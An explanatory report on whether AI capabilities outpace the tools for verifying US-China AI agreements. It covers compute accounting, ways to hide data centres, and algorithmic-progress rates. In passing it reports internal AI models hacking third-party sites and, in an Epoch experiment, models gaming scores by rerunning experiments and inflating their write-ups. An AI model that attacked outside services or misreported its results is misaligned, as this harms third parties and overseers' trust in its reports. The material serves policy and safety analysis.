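# Whether AI capability growth outpaces the tools for verifying AI agreements

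## Agreements that take effect before they can be checked

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between two or more states to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement that restrains their development of it, though both governments now discuss the risks and many people inside the AI companies want the option of slowing down. Researchers have nevertheless drafted agreements. Some of these are commit-now, verify-later agreements, in which the limits would bind from the start but the means of checking some of the states' promises would still have to be built. Such an agreement depends on those means being ready before a hidden breach can do serious harm.

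### What an agreement might limit

One possible agreement would forbid training runs above a compute threshold. A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model. Compute means processing power, measured in arithmetic operations or, more crudely, in numbers of AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of that year were trained with roughly 10^25 operations.

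Other limits would cover how many chips a country may own, how large a data centre may be and where it may be built. An agreement could also restrict how AI is used, for instance by forbidding weapons to fire on a machine's decision alone. It could restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems design and test their successors, because such research might make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combines several of these restrictions. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while people would keep access to today's safe applications.

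Some of these limits would be much easier to break unnoticed than others. A new data centre would be hard to hide because it is a large building with a heavy power supply. But an existing data centre may look the same from outside after it switches from answering customers' questions to running automated research.

### Provers, verifiers and compute

Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement checks whether another is complying. The party showing that it complies is the prover, and the party checking is the verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state is both a prover and a verifier.

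Rivals want verification before they restrain themselves because a state that stops while the other secretly carries on loses ground. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for warning signs that are reliable enough that a breach would very probably be detected, and early enough that it is detected before the cheat gains any meaningful advantage. Early detection is the harder requirement in AI, because a six-month delay in discovering a breach might be tolerable when the technology moves slowly but too long when it moves fast.

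The prover has reasons to resist inspection, because someone who can confirm that a data centre obeys the rules may also learn how its owner trains models, or where a military system is weak. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, takes this point from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. Verifiers also have secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a test of what a model knows about biological weapons. The test may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass them. Drawing on the longer report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack proposes a cryptographic solution in which the verifier's test would run on the prover's private data and reveal only the result.

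Compute is the usual thing to check because it is physical. People carry ideas in their heads and can easily copy software, but training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, housed in buildings that draw electricity and give off heat. Daley points out that once a verifier has identified a data centre, an agreement could oblige its operator to produce logs of how the machines have run. Even without logs, a verifier who knows how much energy reaches a site can estimate how many operations its chips have performed. Wasil and colleagues warn that such an estimate may catch only large violations. It also does not show what the operations were for, which matters if the agreement restricts uses or research.

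Checking declared activity differs from finding undeclared activity. Daley's essay illustrates the difference with a worked example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and neither may carry out such a run unmonitored. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and asks for access when the evidence suggests a breach.

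The records and inventories work well enough for sites that the verifier knows about, but they help much less with hidden chips or data centres. To find those, the verifier has to rely on methods that need no permission from the suspected state: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues list these methods along with ways to evade them. The suspected state could put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it with older chips that do not show up in recent customs data.

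Most proposals draw on a few kinds of tool. Compute accounting means locating AI chips and checking that their declared uses account for all the processing they do. A hardware mechanism is a feature built into AI chips, or a device attached to them, that records or limits what the chips do. A model audit is an outside examination of an AI model, its tests and its developer's practices.

### Verify first, commit first, or make no agreement

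The cautious course is to build verification before committing, in the hope of never depending on a rival's word. Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checks. Daley adds that neither inspection figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could live with, so what counts as good enough verification is partly a choice that better instruments do not settle.

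The 1963 test ban also shows the drawback of verifying first, since the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades. Waiting for verification in AI would likewise leave development unrestrained until engineers had built the tools to check an agreement.

Some people favor committing now and verifying later, so that a limit is in force while better verification tools are being built. Scher and colleagues propose halting dangerous AI advances until development can proceed without the risks they fear, which include human extinction. Their proposal still relies on verification, since it assumes that the parties distrust one another and its limits on training depend on tracking chips. An early commitment could also let inspectors count chips before owners disperse them, and it would give both governments a reason to fund the tools.

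Others would make no agreement, either because they expect the rival to break it or because they would rather keep a lead than accept limits. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up, as Sedensky reported for the Associated Press in *Bessent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China for the United States, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes him but argues the opposite case.

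The two countries could work on AI safety without agreeing to binding limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes "AI safety in parallel", in which they share information about emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, and each improves its own safety work. This requires far less trust than binding limits, but it leaves each side free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

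Verification alone cannot settle the choice between these courses. Daley's example assumes that both states would rather have warning of each other's progress than hide their own. A state that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly does not share this preference, and better monitoring would only make the agreement less attractive to it.

The worry about committing to a limit before it can be checked is that capability growth will make the limit ineffective. An agreement has to set its limit somewhere, for example at a number of operations. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so the limit becomes less adequate over time, and a breach that once took a warehouse of chips can be carried out in a smaller facility that is easier to hide. The tools for detecting breaches are unfinished, and Harack thinks a robust system needs a few more years of work.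 The verification gap is the period in which a limit is needed but nobody can reliably check it. If dangerous capabilities arrive during the gap, each state has little more than the other's word to rely on, and each knows that the other is in the same position. A government that foresees this may cheat early or may not sign.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, the firms developing the most advanced models, called for the missing verification tools in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* dates the request to 28 July. The statement carried 1,171 names, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to the Center for American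 Progress, more than 1,300 people had signed by September, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies.

It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much that would speed up progress, it argues, but capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, so society may need the option to buy time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would not, and at present "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

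They do not ask for a pause, or for any limit to take effect now. The request seems to fit the cautious order best, in which the means are built before anyone decides whether to use them. But it does not cover what should happen if automated research arrives first. The statement's admission deserves weight as evidence on verification because the people making it run the laboratories that a verifier would have to inspect. It is also very general, and the text does not specify which tools are missing, how far along any of them are, or how anyone would check that a slowdown was real.

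The request came in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies paused training on new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic said the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. Neither company adopted a formal pause of its own.

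### Where the US-China talks stand

The May 2026 summit in Beijing between Trump and President Xi Jinping led to government talks on AI between the two countries. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the talks among the summit's most important results, and notes that concerns about access and verification could easily disrupt them. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

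Xi visited the White House later that week, and the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The White House published the American terms in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue".

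Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed at the time that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public record still contained no information on which incidents qualified, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

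Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that these arrangements are not arms control, since they restrain nobody's AI development and have no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan would judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to try to make accidents and misreadings less likely. By that standard, a hotline can be useful without verification, though it does not address the problem of a state deliberately hiding something.

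Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

The most specific result to emerge concerns weapons, and it comes from Bessent's account the next day. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the understanding both as a requirement that humans take part in any military decision the technology makes and as a requirement that no major military operation start without a human being involved. Those are different rules, and without an agreed text an inspector could not say what would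 break either. Compute accounting would be little help, because an inspector cannot tell from a count of chips who ordered a strike. As late as 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. By early December neither government had published terms for verifying this or any other limit on AI.

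Researchers have started the work that such terms would need. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims". The military pledge, for example, is not yet such a claim. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Its authors also want both countries to be able to trust the verification research itself, since a state has little reason to accept results from a tool that only its rival understands. The mechanisms they cover vary in maturity, and they expect that finding arrangements both governments could accept will take more research and testing, and will need to involve public authorities and the AI industry.

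## How far verification lags behind AI capability

AI capability outpaces verification when advances in AI leave the parties to an agreement unable to check well enough whether a limit that still matters is being followed. People use "outpace" to describe at least four different problems, and faster work on verification tools would solve only some of them.

### Four ways of being outpaced

The most obvious problem is that the tools arrive late. Suppose two states ban automated AI research in 2027, and engineers expect to need until 2031 to build a device that confirms what a data centre is computing. If a laboratory becomes able to automate its research in 2029, the verification gap lasts two years.

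Violations can also become too small for working tools to detect. Satellites that reliably spot any data centre drawing 100 megawatts would catch a forbidden training run that needs a site that large, but they would miss the same run once algorithmic progress let it fit in a 10-megawatt building.

Sometimes a test stops measuring the danger an agreement is meant to limit. For example, an agreement might have inspectors test what one copy of a model can do on its own. Even if the results are accurate, a model that passes could still be dangerous when thousands of copies work together.

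Lastly, the stakes can rise until the old level of confidence is no longer enough. Missing one breach in ten may be acceptable while a breach does modest harm. If the harm from a missed breach grows tenfold, the verifier must miss only one in a hundred to keep the expected harm the same.

Building verification tools sooner would solve the problem of tools arriving late. It would not fix a badly chosen measure, which needs a new rule, and it would help detect small violations only if the new tools were also more sensitive. A claim that AI is outpacing verification could refer to any of these problems, but most of the available numbers concern tools arriving late.

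### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a time horizon of 27 hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 27 hours, however long the model itself takes.

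Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The leading models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, while public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's original data showed a much slower pace, with a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, January 2026 update to the measure).

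The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In a data insight from September 2026, the group found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

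A point on Epoch's index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work, so nobody can work out from a gain of 14 points a year how many times more capable AI became. The choice of scale also affects how dramatic progress looks, since the same series of models can improve by steady steps on Epoch's index and by repeated doublings on METR's.

It is less clear whether AI capability growth has sped up. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. These subjects are easy to train for because a computer can mark the answers automatically, so the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to mark.

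### How fast verification is improving

Verification has no comparable curve. The nearest thing is a table in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 report led by Ben Harack. The table gives each of six kinds of agreement two rough ratings, one assuming that states implement it today and one assuming that they do so after five years of serious effort on verification.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
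|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

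The agreements that states could verify today are mostly about sharing and pooling. They resemble older deals over technologies such as civilian nuclear energy, and the main worry is that the recipient will misuse what it gets. A commit-now, verify-later agreement would depend on the data-centre row, because a rule on training or automated research restricts what computers in data centres may do. That row changes from "No" to "Yes". The weapons row barely changes, which suggests that the pledge on military decisions from the Shenzhen summit may remain hard to verify.

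The same report also gives a looser and somewhat more hopeful estimate for data centres, where verification appears possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One way would be to install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, to run confidential checks. Harack's 2026 essay still puts a robust system a few years away. These estimates are too vague to show a trend, but nothing in them suggests that a robust system is any closer.

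In these estimates, Harack and colleagues already assume that algorithmic progress may be rapid, that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres, and that armies and intelligence agencies will run secret work on the same kinds of machine. A system that met their design should therefore cope fairly well as violations get smaller. But the assumptions concern only how the system must perform, so they don't address the risk that it will be built too late.

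The "five years of serious effort" begin only when somebody makes the effort, and there is little sign that anyone has yet done so on the scale assumed in the report. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant's account of a workshop, gives an idea of the field's size. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, started the workshop, which brought about 40 people to Berkeley for two days, including independent researchers and staff from companies, think tanks and universities. They mostly agreed on a first product to aim for. The prover would declare what its data centre is computing, and the verifier would check the declaration with devices added to the existing machines and a secure cluster that lets very little information out.

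Agreeing on a design is progress for a field whose members had not previously met to divide up the work. But the account describes the field as "still tiny" and short of skilled people and money. Its author found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for treaties, which matters because China would have to trust the result.

The larger institutions that might speed up work on verification are still mostly proposals. In response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, the think tank IFP proposed a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, along with shared hardware for testing it, prize competitions, research programmes at two federal agencies and a fully verifiable data centre. These proposals are sensible, but the need for a shared testbed implies that researchers don't yet have an adequate one.

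Verification also has to cover a growing amount of hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. By the time a verification device for existing data centres is ready, it will have to be installed in many more of them.

### What a wait of two or five years would mean

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow roughly a hundredfold during a two-year wait for verification tools (about 6.7 doublings) and roughly a hundred-thousandfold during a five-year wait (about 16.7 doublings). Each additional year of delay multiplies that growth by about ten.

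These figures are illustrations of the mismatch, not forecasts. A hundredfold increase on 27 hours is 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, and a task that long is at least imaginable. The five-year figure is about 2.8 million hours, or about 1,400 years of full-time work for one person. METR could not time anyone on such a task, and it already has trouble with much shorter ones. In January, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

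The answer also depends heavily on the doubling time. At the older rate of seven months, two years would bring an elevenfold increase and five years about a 380-fold increase. Both rates come from the same organisation, yet the increases they imply over five years differ by a factor of more than 250.

Even if the trend did hold, a hundredfold longer time horizon would not mean a hundredfold more capability, let alone danger. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases on METR's scale.

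METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One plausible kind of error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The larger uncertainty in predicting dates is whether the doubling will continue, which past data cannot settle.

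Verification also has no steady rate of improvement to compare with a hundredfold increase. A method for checking data centres remains unfit for use between rivals for a long time and then, if the work succeeds, becomes good enough. The useful comparison is between the date when a limit becomes necessary and the date when verifiers can reliably check it.

### When a dangerous capability might arrive

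Much of the debate about the earlier date concerns automated AI research. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028, and a simple forecasting model from METR predicts that more than 99 percent of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. Serious danger won't necessarily begin at either date. IFP points out that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, which would make the extra risk smaller than the statement's signatories fear.

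Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Amodei's most specific worry is about hacking. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, a group of models attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar tendencies could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

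That would put the danger between March and September 2027, well before anyone expects verification of data centres to be ready. The stakes would also rise, because the same kind of failure would do far more harm within a year. Amodei sees data that outsiders do not, but the essay presents this as a worry, not a measured forecast. It argues that developers should slow capability growth now. If that is right, the verification gap already exists, because a limit is needed today and Harack and colleagues' table still lists "No" for data centres.

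The strongest outside support for Amodei's account comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal records and interviews with its researchers. According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to three times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that a naive extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, in less than a year.

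Other people cannot fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to keep useful information from competitors. A doubled rate at one company also does not show when full automation would happen. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

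Direct tests of research ability give more reason for doubt. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment from October in which models had to invent a training method. Epoch chose a technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and used two models that had never seen the paper about it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on a specialised processor and had to beat a strong existing method. They had no internet access and had to do all the work themselves, from thinking of ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results.

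Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older techniques. That figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch corrected for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original and successful than they were. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not fully match the human method either, even though the human paper was probably in their training data.

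This result is good evidence that AI could not replace human researchers in October 2026, at least on this kind of problem. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because it covers one invention and a few models, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. The result is compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because AI can speed up research considerably without inventing methods on its own.

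The weakness shows up in other work that calls for judgment. In tests that accompanied METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for employees.

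Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between AI performance on tests and in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies, Naam compares the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The task lengths estimated from METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings. If real-world performance grew as fast as METR's measure but trailed it by that much, the delay would be about a year and a half, which would give verifiers little extra time. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the delay grows every month. But four months is a short period to support that conclusion, and the comparison includes little or no data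 from Anthropic, which may be ahead.

Some researchers expect full automation to take much longer. Ege Erdil, for example, gave a median estimate of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

If serious work on verification began in January 2027 and took the full five years, states could check compliance with rules on data centres from the start of 2032. That would be more than four years after the danger Amodei describes and at least three years after the date laboratory leaders give for automated research. It would be about the same time as automation in METR's simple model and eight years before Erdil's median. If the work took only three years, the tools would still arrive after 2028, but two years before METR's date.

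The forecasts disagree about whether verification will be late at all, and they differ too widely for a government to plan around a single date. A government still has reason to worry about lateness even if it doubts the earliest forecasts. In the same debate, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and a five-year programme that began today would not be finished by then.

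## Compute accounting and the shrinking size of a violation

Compute accounting, which tracks AI chips and the work they do, needs less new technology than most other kinds of verification, so an agreement that took effect soon would depend heavily on it. But it becomes less reliable as violations get smaller.

### How compute accounting works

Inspectors would begin by registering existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which each country reports where its AI chips are and how many each data centre holds. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips, while cameras show whether anyone removes chips between visits. The first count would be difficult because millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

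New chips are easier to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and confirm that it reaches a registered data centre.

The next step is to compare the work an operator declares with the total its chips could have done. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that permitted jobs used 7 million of them, at most 200,000 remain for a forbidden training run. The operator passes if a run of that size would be too small to matter.

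Real jobs are harder to add up because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An honest job can therefore use more operations than the finished model seems to require, and a cheat could hide forbidden work in the difference. Small breaches at declared and undeclared sites could also add up to a large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a safety margin for this, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

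Finally, inspectors have to look for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the route least likely to be caught. A perfect audit of declared data centres achieves little if a state can train the same model in a secret one.

Inspectors could begin some of this work with present technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry of chips could be ready in less than a year, and that physical inspections could start at once if governments allowed them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a short version of their report, compares the visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaty. Inspectors could also interview staff and confirm that a chip is switched off.

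Confirming what a running chip is doing is much harder. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work, but this requires a separate data centre that both sides trust. They could instead read the operator's code, which needs no new technology but exposes the secrets a prover most wants to protect. Devices that check the work without revealing it are still in development.

### Why hidden chips are the weak point

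Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine which parts of such a system would keep working as violations shrink. They start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, someone must be monitoring it. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

- **Preventing escape from the control regime:** chips at monitored sites must not do forbidden work.
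- **Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition:** new chips must all go to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** inspectors must find any existing chips that are outside the system.

They then sort the policies in eight proposals under these headings. Five come from works discussed above: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues and the reports by Wasil, Harack, Baker, and Scher and Thiergart. The other three are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The proposals overlap a great deal and focus mostly on chips at monitored sites. For Aguirre's proposal and the pause button plan, Koopmanschap and Barten list no policies for finding hidden chips.

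For each sub-problem, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute at which a policy stops working. They measure facilities in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. They use data from Epoch AI, which counts a chip as 2.3 H100-equivalents if it can perform 2.3 times as many operations as an H100.

Monitoring known sites remains effective in their analysis, because inspectors watch every chip and can cut the power if other checks fail. Tracking new chips also remains effective, since governments could halt production as a last resort. A secret chip factory might become feasible if cheats could use simpler chips, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

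Detection of hidden capacity fails first, because smaller sites employ fewer people, use less power and look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how much capacity might already be hidden. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in a general category for China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for ten secret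 clusters of 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI set out to catalogue only large, visible sites, so the 15 percent does not mean that owners have hidden the other 85 percent. The figure also appears to come from an earlier count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American data centres with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The ownership figure is more useful for judging what is missing, although an inspector cannot locate the chips from an owner's name.

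### What satellites and electricity records can find

Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful clue. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual from above.

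A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for a limit at 10 megawatts is weak. It comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer evaluated software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but the largest of these drew only 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public ones.

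Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company can easily see a constant draw of 10 megawatts, but somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use that much, as do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 megawatts, a data centre is one of millions of medium-sized customers. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, and a cheat could avoid the records by generating its own electricity.

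A government breaking a treaty would try to hide the site, so the estimate of 10,000 H100-equivalents may be too optimistic. When Koopmanschap and Barten allow for deliberate concealment, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Vibration or noise sensors might help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby.

### How algorithmic progress shrinks a violation

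Suppose a dangerous capability needs a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and algorithmic progress cuts that number to a third each year while the length of the run stays the same. The run would need about 33,000 after one year, about 11,000 after two years, and 10,000 after about 2.1 years.

If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀(*r*) years. Estimates of *r* vary widely. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent range of two to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the method, and forecasts about 20 for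 the following year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time from 100,000 to 10,000 | Time from 100,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Study of models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | High end for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
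| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 50-fold | High end for Epoch AI | 7 months | 1.2 years |

At a threefold or faster rate, the forbidden run would pass the 10,000 mark before even a three-year programme to build better verification tools finished. At a twofold rate, it would pass the mark shortly after the programme ended.

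The estimates in the studies that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. They differ so much partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. Most of the studies leave out much of the progress in post-training, when developers refine a model after its main training run.

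MIRI's high figures include post-training. They measure catch-up progress, which is how much less compute later developers need to match an existing capability. That is the relevant measure for a cheat who wants to copy something a rival has built, but it is less useful for estimating how much compute the first developer needs.

Distillation can also suddenly reduce the compute needed to reproduce a capability. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

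Hidden projects may benefit less than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a few changes account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, and that these changes help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, replacing an older kind of network with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 on a tiny run and 26 on a run 30 times larger. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from developers spending more on training. If so, an agreement that capped training would also slow the fall in the compute needed for a violation.

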